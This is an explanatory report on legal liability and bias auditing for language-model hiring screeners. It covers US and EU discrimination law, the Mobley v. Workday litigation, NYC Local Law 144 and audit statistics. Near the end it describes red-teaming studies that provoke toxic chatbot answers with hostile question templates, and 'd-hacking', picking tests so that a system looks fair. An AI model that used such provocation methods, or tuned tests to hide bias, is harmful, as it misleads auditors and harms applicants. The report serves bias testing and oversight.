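z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. The result is 1.93, just short of the two standard errors that courts often look for. With twice as many applicants and the same selection rates, it would be 2.73. The same screener could therefore be easier to challenge at a large employer than at a small one.

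The challenged practice might be the phrase "cultural fit", the cutoff or the screener as a whole. Title VII lets a claimant treat a decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. A screener is easier to separate into parts than a hiring committee, because someone with access can rerun the same résumés and change one step. An employer could therefore demand a more specific claim, even though the applicant lacks the access needed to run that test.

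The employer must then prove business necessity, for which it would need evidence that the model's judgment of cultural fit relates to the work. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reports a concern among scholars that this defence could protect discrimination through proxies, since an employer can show that it designed the system to optimise for business needs.

Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory practice that would also meet its needs.

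An employer can't defend a biased résumé screen by balancing the numbers of people hired later in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a racially balanced final result was no defence to a claim that an earlier test had excluded a disproportionate share of Black candidates.

### Whether another prompt or cutoff is an alternative

Title VII does not require the alternative employment practice to be a different kind of test, so a new prompt could qualify. Changing the prompt costs little, and the parties can measure the effect by running old résumés through the system again. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, Mistral Small's race gap was far smaller when the prompt left out Meta's company details. The gap favoured Black candidates, but Title VII also protects White applicants.

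The claimant would also have to show that the shorter prompt served the employer equally well. Karvonen and Marks measured who got interviews but not who would have done the job well, so their results support only half of the claimant's argument.

An employer's knowledge matters because an employer can hardly refuse an alternative it has never considered. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* gives the example of Amazon, which discovered in 2015 that a résumé-screening algorithm it had built but not used was penalising women. If Amazon had used the tool knowing this, adjusting the algorithm would have been an obvious alternative.

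Meta adopted a remedy of this kind after the US government sued it in 2022 over how it delivered housing advertisements. It agreed to add a second algorithm, the Variance Reduction System, to rebalance the results of the first. The case ended in a settlement, so it doesn't establish that a court would require an employer to do the same.

A lower cutoff is harder to defend as an alternative. In the earlier bell-curve example, inviting half of group A instead of a quarter raised the impact ratio above four-fifths but roughly doubled the number of interviews. An employer with time for twenty interviews could reasonably say the lower cutoff didn't meet its needs. But if the same résumé scores 6 on one run and 7 on the next, a claimant might propose treating those scores as a tie and drawing lots.

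Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs based on race or sex.

The timing of a change also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for a mostly White group of firefighters who sued their city for throwing out the results of a promotion exam after seeing large racial disparities. An employer that discards a finished shortlist because of its racial make-up therefore takes a legal risk. Comparing several prompts before the first real application arrives is safer, because the Court accepted that employers may consider how to design a fair test before they use it.

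### A biased summary read by a manager

An employer is responsible for its hiring process even when a manager makes the decision. If a real employer's figures covered enough applicants and showed a racial gap like the one Zollo and colleagues traced to a model's summaries, those figures could support a disparate-impact claim against the employer's use of the summaries.

The manager's involvement makes causation harder to prove. The employer could say that the manager read the original résumés, ignored the adjectives or had a separate reason for each rejection. The claimant would need to compare decisions made with and without the summaries, and few employers are likely to have kept records of both.

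Disparate treatment fits even less well. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court accepted that a supervisor's bias can make an employer liable even if someone else makes the final decision, but that reasoning depends on the supervisor's intent. A manager who believes a slanted summary may not intend to discriminate, and it is unclear whether the software's behaviour could count as anyone's intent.

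### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The EEOC also deleted its guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms. In June 2026 the Justice Department moved further away from disparate impact enforcement by issuing an opinion against the EEOC's older guidelines.

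A private claimant can still file a charge with the EEOC and then sue. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, which represents older Americans, has supported disparate impact theory in the Workday case. The loss of federal investigations is still large in practice, because an investigator can demand an employer's selection data before any lawsuit, whereas a rejected applicant usually has only a rejection email to start from.

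The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement doesn't cover intentional discrimination, so agencies could still pursue an employer whose prompt named race or sex. The courts might narrow disparate-impact law further. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* describes doubts about whether that law is constitutional, which grew after *Ricci* and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. The chapter argues for reading both decisions narrowly, so that employers and developers can correct systems that look neutral but produce unequal results.

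### Workday as the employer's agent

The leading American case on AI hiring tools is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer turned him down. Once, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50. Software might infer his race and age from his résumé, which listed his 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college.

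Mobley alleged that the tools relied on biased training data and that personality tests disadvantaged people with his conditions. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

Workday argued that discrimination law didn't cover it, because it was a software vendor, not an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination define an employer to include "any agent" of one. She held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand over a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program performs that function.

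Lin tested the theory with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that use it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination could succeed only if the employer knew. It therefore seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

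She also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and excludes those over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because its product plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The provider of the email service that delivers the rejections isn't an agent either.

The ruling let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley had found the jobs himself and had not adequately alleged that Workday found candidates for employers. She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, but said Mobley could ask to restore them if evidence of intent emerged.

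A screener built on a language model may or may not be comparable to a spreadsheet. The vendor can say that its software merely applied the customer's rule if the employer types "reject anyone who graduated before 2015". But if the prompt is "look for cultural fit", the model has to interpret the phrase, which looks much more like taking part in the decision. A vendor that writes the template and sets the default cutoff would find the spreadsheet comparison even harder to make.

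### The age claim becomes a collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged forty and over so that they could join the age claim. The threshold for this step is low because the judge looks mainly at the allegations. Workday can later use the evidence to have the group broken up (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025).

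One tool the order describes, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to extract skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said the tool didn't recommend or screen out anyone. Lin replied that Mobley's theory covered participation in the decision, which is broader than automatic rejection, and that a "low" score could amount to denying someone a recommendation.

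Workday also argued that its customers choose which features to use, so no single policy affected everyone. Lin answered that the collective included only people whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and left out anyone screened solely by criteria the employer had chosen. Differences between employers didn't defeat the claim at this stage, because statistics might still show an overall effect on older applicants.

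That definition would be hard to apply to the summary version of the screener, because a paragraph about an applicant isn't obviously a score, a ranking or a refusal to recommend, even if it leads a manager to reject the person. A claimant might still challenge such a tool, but would need to define the affected group differently.

The potential group is very large. Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period, though Lin noted that this figure ignored the limits in the group's definition.

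### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have taken that view. Lin disagreed in March 2026, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). An older applicant's rights may therefore depend on which court hears the case.

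*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, a law-firm summary by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 ruling on evidence. A magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had selected the data and the tests served to provide legal advice. The judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because Workday had no right to obtain it on demand, although some of those customers had told the claimants to ask Workday.

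The decision shows how hard these cases are to prove. Workday had tested its tools for bias, and its customers held the records of who applied, but the plaintiffs could get neither the tests nor the records from Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce demographic reports about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools in its hiring.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed. The claimants say that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and she held that the law could therefore apply even to people who live elsewhere and seek jobs in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a vendor acting as an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, so claimants don't first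 have to prove that a customer broke the law.

The same ruling allowed a disability claim based on proxies, such as gaps in employment for medical treatment, to proceed. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the claimants had not obtained permission to add it. Workday denies all the allegations. In a statement quoted by Reuters and carried in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company said that its technology considers only job qualifications and that its tools don't make hiring decisions.

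### Where the case stands

On 14 September 2026 the claimants asked Lin to let the case proceed as a class action, according to Reuters reporting that Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) relayed in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The claims now cover race, sex, age and disability.

Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened most of those people. Workday also says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. The claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the available data didn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

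Another argument is that the claimants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. If the tools were excluding people on a large scale, one might expect a difference. But this comparison could easily miss a smaller effect. Suppose a biased tool cut an applicant's chance of an interview from 5 per cent to 3.6 per cent. In 112 applications, the expected number of interviews would fall from about six to four, a difference that luck alone could produce.

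Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. So far, the court has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone. In its 2024 order, it had to assume Mobley's allegations were true, and in its 2025 order, it decided only who should receive notice of the lawsuit. The tools in dispute may not be language models. The agency reasoning would also apply to a language model because it depends on the function that employers delegate, but the case has established no facts about prompts or sampling.

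### State rules on automated decisions

*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveyed 75 state and federal bills introduced between January 2022 and September 2024. It sorts their methods into four kinds: banning a use of AI, regulating the process around it, restricting its inputs, and testing or correcting its outputs. Output rules were the most common method of addressing bias. They are also best able to catch a disparity caused by a prompt or a cutoff. Input rules can miss such a disparity because a résumé that doesn't state the applicant's race may still reveal it through a university or postcode.

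California's rules mainly concern outcomes. Regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Under these regulations, an employer's testing for bias, or failure to test, is relevant to a claim. Employers must also keep these systems' data for four years, which could help an applicant who needs a comparison group. Separate privacy regulations require covered businesses, from 1 January 2027, to give notice when they use certain automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring.

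Illinois combines all three approaches in an amendment to its Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. Employers may not use AI in recruitment or hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. This applies whichever step causes the disparity, even if the employer did not intend it. The law also bars the use of ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group, which restricts an input, and requires employers to disclose their use of AI.

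Colorado's 2024 act went further on process by requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. In August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 to leave time for amendments, so employers should check the current text and start date before relying on the 2024 version.

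### Direct discrimination and proof in the EU

EU law divides its rules on employment discrimination among several directives. Directive 2000/78/EC, mentioned earlier, covers age, disability, religion or belief, and sexual orientation. Directive 2000/43/EC covers race and ethnic origin, and Directive 2006/54/EC covers sex.

Direct discrimination needs no intent under any of them, so the law in Europe treats the version of the screener that reacts to names very differently. If the screener accepts a résumé under a German name and rejects the same résumé under a Turkish one, the claimant can compare her treatment with how the employer would have treated someone else in a comparable situation. A matched-pair test comes close to measuring that difference. If the name signals ethnic origin, she can argue direct discrimination even though nobody at the company knew of the effect.

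An employer can't normally justify direct discrimination as efficient. Only narrow exceptions apply, such as a genuine requirement of the job. Age is different, because national law may allow even an explicit age limit if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

The same argument could apply to a manager who relies on a biased summary. If the applicant's name changed the summary and the summary changed the decision, the manager's good faith is no defence. When the cause is a neutral instruction, such as one to assess "cultural fit", the claim would usually be for indirect discrimination. The employer then has to show that the criterion was necessary by explaining why a less harmful one would not have worked. In the United States, the claimant has to identify the less harmful alternative.

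The applicant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer, which must prove that it did not discriminate. This shift helps the applicant most when only the employer can explain a decision, but the applicant still needs evidence to establish the initial facts.

The EU's Court of Justice has given applicants limited help in obtaining evidence of discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), an employer had rejected a woman twice, and she wanted to know whom it had hired. The court held that she had no right to the information, but that a complete refusal to disclose anything could count towards the presumption of discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), it held that an employer with an opaque pay system must prove the system fair once women show that they earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. A hiring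 screener is arguably opaque in the same way if nobody outside the company can read its prompt, though a rejected applicant rarely has the figures on other candidates needed for a similar comparison.

Sampling adds a difficulty that neither legal system has resolved. In the simplified screener described earlier, group B's chance of an interview was four percentage points lower than group A's, so the screener would reject about four more of every hundred group B applicants than if it had treated them like group A. Someone could detect the extra rejections statistically, but nobody could tell which applicants would otherwise have been interviewed.

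Many people never bring a claim. Reuters attributes the small number of American lawsuits partly to applicants not knowing that an employer used AI. Even applicants who know usually don't see the prompt or the other candidates' results.

### Stereotyped text without a decision

A stereotyped assessment may do a woman no measurable harm if she still gets the interview. Employment law mostly concerns hiring, pay and conditions, so she would struggle to identify a decision to challenge. Title VII also forbids employers to classify applicants in ways that would "tend to deprive" them of opportunities because of a protected trait, but she would still have to connect the assessment to a lost opportunity.

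Harassment law covers some generated text. The EU directives define harassment as unwanted conduct, related to a protected ground, that has the purpose or effect of violating a person's dignity and creating a hostile or degrading environment. Intent is again unnecessary. A recruitment chatbot that insulted an applicant's religion might meet the definition, but a mildly stereotyped assessment that the applicant never sees almost certainly would not.

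In *Generative Discrimination*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on generative AI, Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Mittelstadt and Wachter separate discriminatory content and harassment from legally difficult cases such as unbalanced content and harmful stereotypes. For example, one image of a white man as a company director wrongs nobody in particular, but a system that nearly always depicts directors that way may do cumulative harm. They argue that both providers and deployers should be liable for discriminatory outputs, and that EU law needs updating to deal with these cases.

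European discrimination law can sometimes apply without an identified victim. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian company's director said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters because customers didn't want them in their homes. The Court of Justice held that the statement itself was direct discrimination in recruitment, since it was likely to deter people from applying. If a chatbot on an employer's careers page told visitors that a job suited young men, a court might reason the same way. *Feryn* would be little help against a stereotype in an internal assessment, because it would not deter anyone from applying.

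## How to audit the whole application

An employer, vendor or outside auditor can rerun a hiring screener, which a rejected applicant can rarely do. Whoever runs the audit should test the exact configuration that will handle real applications, because a result for the model alone may not apply to the whole screener. The four versions of the simplified screener had very different impact ratios even though they used the same model weights. A short test prompt can also give misleading results, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added a real employer's details.

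Testing models on their own can still help an employer rule out those with strong stereotypes before building a screener, but the finished screener needs its own test.

### An audit of the screener

The auditor first records everything that could change a decision. For the screener, that includes the exact model version, the system prompt and template, the job description, the sampling settings, the number of drafts, the reward model, any filter, and the cutoff. The auditor should also record what happens when a filter blocks a draft, and whether anyone reads the rejected applications. If the vendor won't disclose its prompt, the auditor can note only the vendor's version number and the date. Neumann and colleagues' results suggest testing a recruiter's real account as well as a new one, because hidden text about the user can change a ranking.

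Next, the auditor builds matched pairs from real résumés for the job. Each group needs several names so that one unusual name doesn't determine the result. Other pairs might differ in a career break or a graduation date. An automatic check like Chen and Xiao's can catch accidental changes to the qualifications. In their check, 505 of 510 résumé versions passed.

The auditor should also include pairs in which one candidate is clearly stronger, because a screener that rejected everyone would pass any matched-pair test. In Chen and Xiao's study, a simple keyword-matching program changed 4 per cent of its comparisons when the presentation changed, but it gave the stronger candidate the higher score only 49 per cent of the time. The most accurate language model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so 78 per cent of the time but changed 30 per cent of its comparisons.

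The auditor then runs each résumé several times through the full chain, including the selection step, the filter and the cutoff. Some pairs of identical résumés should be included as a control. If 6 per cent of identical pairs get different decisions, a rate of 7 per cent for pairs with different names is little evidence of bias. When the employer invites the best twenty applicants, the test résumés have to compete in a realistic pool.

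The auditor compares the final decisions and counts how many changed in each direction. Comparing the quality of the text is not a substitute, as Zollo and colleagues' tests of résumé summaries showed. If a manager makes the decision, the auditor should either include managers in the test or state that the audit covers only what managers receive. The auditor should also calculate selection rates for real applicants, which can reveal a disadvantage that no matched pair was designed to find.

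If there is a gap, the auditor looks for its cause by changing one step at a time and restoring it before changing the next.

| Change | Likely cause if the gap shrinks |
|---|---|
| Remove the names | The model's response to names |
| Cut the company description | The wording of the prompt |
| Keep a random draft instead of the best-scored one | The reward model or best-of-n |
| Restore the vendor's default cutoff | The employer's decision rule |
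| Use a different model in the same chain | Associations in the original model's weights |

The results show which repairs would work, but not always how much each component contributed to the disparity. In the simplified screener, always taking the more probable answer produced a gap of 100 percentage points. Sampling the answer instead cut the gap by 96 points, and deleting the names cut it by 100. Those reductions add up to almost twice the original gap because a gap that large required both the names and the original sampling setting.

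### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a two-point gap around a selection rate of 20 per cent, such as 21 per cent for one group and 19 per cent for the other. The usual standard is 5 per cent significance, which limits false alarms when there is no gap, and 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting a gap of this size. With separate applicants in each group, the number needed per group is

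n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power, and p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates. The formula gives about 6,300 applicants per group, or 12,600 in all. Detecting a one-point gap would take about four times as many.

Matched pairs can need fewer because both versions have the same qualifications. A strong résumé passes under either name and a weak one fails under either, so most pairs add no random variation to the comparison. If D is the share of pairs that get different decisions and g is the gap, the number of pairs is roughly

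n = 7.85 × D / g²

| Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed for a two-point gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 980 |
| 15% | 2,900 |
| 32% | 6,300 |

The last row shows the case where the two decisions in a pair are unrelated, so matching would have no benefit. Random sampling of the model's outputs moves a screener closer to that case by making paired decisions less related. Running each version several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but even a thousand runs on ten résumés would cover only ten applicants.

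Every new prompt creates another configuration. An employer with 20 job templates would need 39,200 runs to test 980 pairs on each. Testing so many templates also produces false alarms. If none of the 20 had a gap and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 64 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent significance level by 20 lowers that chance to about 5 per cent but nearly doubles the number of cases each test needs.

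Showing that a new prompt changed the gap is even harder, because the measurements before and after both contain error. An auditor who tests each prompt on different applicants would need about 12,600 applicants per group for each prompt to detect a two-point change.

### How the choice of test can change the result

A large sample doesn't help if the test is unrepresentative. Zollo and colleagues demonstrated this with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers. Testers often use another language model to write the questions, so the researchers examined whether the choice of that model matters.

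Researchers had seven models each write 1,000 question templates, such as "Why do you not like GROUP people?", and inserted "women" as the group. Four chatbots answered the questions, and the researchers counted how often the answers exceeded a toxicity threshold. Llama 3 8B performed worst across all the question writers, but it appeared to be the best when Mistral 7B wrote the questions. A company that tested only with Mistral 7B's questions could have unknowingly chosen the worst chatbot.

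Another experiment placed hostile questions about gay people after zero, one, three or five ordinary exchanges about school mathematics or health. When the hostile question came first, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model appeared more discriminatory than the nine-billion version, but in longer conversations the smaller model consistently did better. The size of the effect varied with the subject and with who wrote the question.

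These were small models from 2024, and toxic replies to hostile questions are very different from hiring decisions. The results are most relevant to a recruitment chatbot that talks to applicants. They also give an auditor of the screener a reason to use several sets of test cases and to include whatever text normally comes before the résumé.

Zollo and colleagues warn that this sensitivity allows "d-hacking", or discrimination hacking, a term from earlier work by Emily Black and others. It means finding, deliberately or by accident, a test that makes a system look fair although the result won't hold in use. A company can do this by choosing a favourable fairness metric, or by varying the names, the résumés, the prompt or the number of attempts. If a test has 80 per cent power, a screener with the gap the test was designed to detect will still pass one time in five. Over five independent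 tests, its chance of passing at least once is 67 per cent.

The same thing can happen to an employer that is honestly looking for a fairer prompt. Suppose it tests 20 prompts, each with a true gap of four points, using a separate set of 500 applicants per group for each prompt. Random error would usually give at least one prompt a measured gap close to zero, even though all 20 are equally unfair. Searching for a better prompt is still worthwhile, but the employer should retest the chosen prompt on new résumés and keep a record of the prompts that did worse.

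### What New York City's law measures

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-studied attempt to require bias audits of hiring tools. Employers may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

If the software selects applicants or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. In both cases, the auditor then calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

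An audit that uses the median score as its cutoff can miss the effect of the employer's real cutoff. In the earlier bell-curve example, with equally large groups, 54 per cent of group A and 46 per cent of group B would score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer sets a cutoff that only the top 10 per cent of group A pass, the real ratio is 0.69, but the audit would still report 0.85.

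Much of the evidence may also come from other companies. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an audit can pool data from several employers, even if they were filling different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. The result might therefore reflect little or none of the effect of that employer's own prompt.

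The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, though other discrimination laws still apply.

### Which tools escape the law

Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023) quotes the legal definition, which covers only tools that produce "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation." A version of the screener that writes a paragraph for a manager might not be covered, even if its summaries change who gets an interview.

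The tool must also substantially assist or replace human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies only on the output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit. An employer can stay outside the law by calling the score one factor among several, although people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly.

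Software that searches a résumé database for people who haven't applied is exempt too. Vendors themselves have no duty to conduct audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules also leave it largely to the auditor to decide how to gain access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What the audits contained

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers in the law's first months. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. An outsider can't tell whether the others broke the law or don't use a tool it covers. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

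In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53 per cent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Some of the evidence had little to do with the tool's behaviour. In one case, the auditor used a random-number function to generate the applicants' scores.

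Missing information was the most common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, and the records show that a group had a applicants of whom s were selected, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

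The earlier screener selected 45 of 150 women, or 30 per cent, and 40 per cent of men. If another 50 applicants had not stated their sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 22.5 to 47.5 per cent. If the men's rate stayed at 40 per cent, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.19.

Gerchick and colleagues applied these limits to the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed the missing applicants resembled the rest.

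### Whether the law would catch a changed prompt

An employer could rewrite its prompt the day after an audit and use the new version for a year before the next audit. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, by Gauri Sharma and Maryam Molamohammadi, notes that the rules assume static systems and don't specify whether small changes require a new assessment.

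Even the next audit could miss bias introduced by a new prompt, because it combines results from before and after the change. Suppose the impact ratio is 0.95 under the old prompt and 0.70 under the new one. If each prompt handles half the year's applicants and the favoured group's selection rate stays the same, the annual ratio is about 0.83. An instruction to prefer recent graduates could go undetected in every audit, because the law doesn't require figures by age.

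Readers of the published reports would also have trouble telling whether a tool had changed. Gerchick and colleagues found both 2023 and 2024 reports for 13 employers or vendors, but without version numbers they couldn't tell whether a different result came from a different tool. Some organisations had also replaced the earlier report with the new one at the same web address.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached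 the responsible department.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI, conducts Local Law 144 audits.) The department declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. That may change. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement across the department's work under a new commissioner with more money and staff. Stricter enforcement would lead to more audits, but it wouldn't make employers repeat an audit after changing a prompt.

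### Testing in the pipeline

The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on bias in language models, updated in March 2026, treats testing as part of everyday software work. Developers run quick bias checks before saving a change to the shared code, fuller tests when they combine changes, and a realistic trial before release. If a measure of bias exceeds a set limit, the software blocks the release, however much the new version improves in other ways.

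After release, the organisation samples live traffic and watches for drift. A control chart marks the range expected from past results and raises an alert when a measure stays outside it. For critical applications, the system should then automatically revert to the last version known to be fair while engineers investigate.

The guidance also sorts applications by risk. Employment screening starts at "high", and the level rises one step if the application involves subjects such as age or produces open-ended text. A screener that writes assessments would therefore be "critical". For critical applications, the guidance calls for human approval of every decision, a way to appeal, a complete audit trail, a bias assessment for each release and a monthly external audit.

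This approach would catch many changes that an annual audit misses, but only if the tests run on the whole application. The guidance attributes bias mainly to training data, language and model architecture, and it describes rollback as a return to an earlier model version. Restoring an earlier model wouldn't fix a disparity caused by a new template or a higher cutoff. The organisation needs to store the full configuration so that it can restore it, though it may be unable to if the provider has retired the old model.

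Live monitoring is also insensitive at most employers. With 200 applicants per group each month and selection rates around 20 per cent, the difference between two groups' rates has a standard error of about four percentage points. A control chart with the common limit of three standard errors would therefore flag only a shift of about 12 points or more in a single month. Testers can detect smaller gaps with matched pairs because they can create as many pairs as they need.

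### Rules that would cover the configuration

Sharma and Molamohammadi propose a new audit at least every quarter and after any vendor update, change in the cutoff or major change in the applicant pool. The last condition would cover the earlier case in which a popular job advertisement lowers the impact ratio.

A rule that requires retesting after any "material change" would need to define the term. The size of the edit is a poor guide, since two words in a prompt can matter more than a new page of instructions. A regulator could instead require the vendor to rerun a stored set of matched résumés after every change, and to carry out a full audit if more decisions changed than in a control run or if the gap between groups grew beyond a set limit. The vendor would still need to rerun the set on a schedule to catch unannounced changes by the model's provider.

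Logs make it possible to investigate later. Sharma and Molamohammadi propose that companies record the system version, settings and cutoff behind each decision, along with vendor updates and manual overrides. For a language model, the log should also include the full prompt, the discarded drafts and any repeated runs. If an employer then discovers a fault, it can identify the affected applicants and reconsider them, as the paper recommends, even if they had no reason to suspect the software.

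Gerchick and colleagues want version numbers in every report, results at the cutoffs employers actually use, limits that show the effect of missing data, and a central archive that preserves old audits. They also suggest that lawmakers consider, in future laws, letting auditors run any test they choose through a remote connection, without seeing the model's weights. To find the cause of a gap in the screener's results, and not only the gap itself, auditors would need that connection to let them read and replace the prompts and switch off the selection step.

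Local Law 144 puts every duty on the employer, who often can't inspect or repair the vendor's software. A better division would follow control:

| Organisation | What it controls | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, model updates and its own system messages | Share test results, announce changes and keep old versions available for comparison |
| Vendor | Template, sampling settings, selection step and default cutoff | Test the full chain after each change and give auditors access |
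| Employer | Job description, actual cutoff and human review | Test its own changes and report selection rates by group |

Someone also has to be responsible for the whole application, because parts that pass separately can produce a disparity together. The employer is the natural choice to monitor final decisions because only it sees them all, but its contract would need to require the vendor to help find and fix faults. The EU divides monitoring duties in a similar way.

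### Cost, secrecy, sensitive data and gaming

The computing cost of these tests is often modest. If one run of the screener costs two cents and each pair takes two runs, testing 980 pairs once costs about $39, and testing them on 20 templates costs less than $800. Preparing realistic résumés, paying an auditor and testing human reviewers cost far more. Small employers could share the expense by relying on the vendor's tests for the parts they haven't changed.

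Secrecy is a weaker objection to an audit than to publishing the prompt. A vendor can show its prompt to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the public report can describe the results without quoting the prompt. But Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that under Local Law 144 a vendor can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. A right of access for auditors would have to override that refusal.

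Employers have their own reason to avoid learning about bias in their systems. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for a violation at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case could cost much more, so publishing a bad audit may be riskier than publishing none. Lawmakers could protect employers that test and promptly repair their systems, but broad protection would deprive rejected applicants of evidence. A narrower rule might limit penalties for faults that employers find and fix, while still letting applicants claim compensation for harm those faults had already caused.

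Matched-pair tests need no sensitive data about real applicants, because the tester chooses the signs of group membership. Reporting real outcomes requires applicants to disclose their race and sex, which many prefer not to do. New York doesn't allow auditors to guess the missing data. This rule avoids misclassifying people but leaves the wide uncertainty that Gerchick and colleagues measured. Employers can collect the information on a separate voluntary form, keep it from the screener and recruiters, and publish the range of results that are possible given the missing answers.

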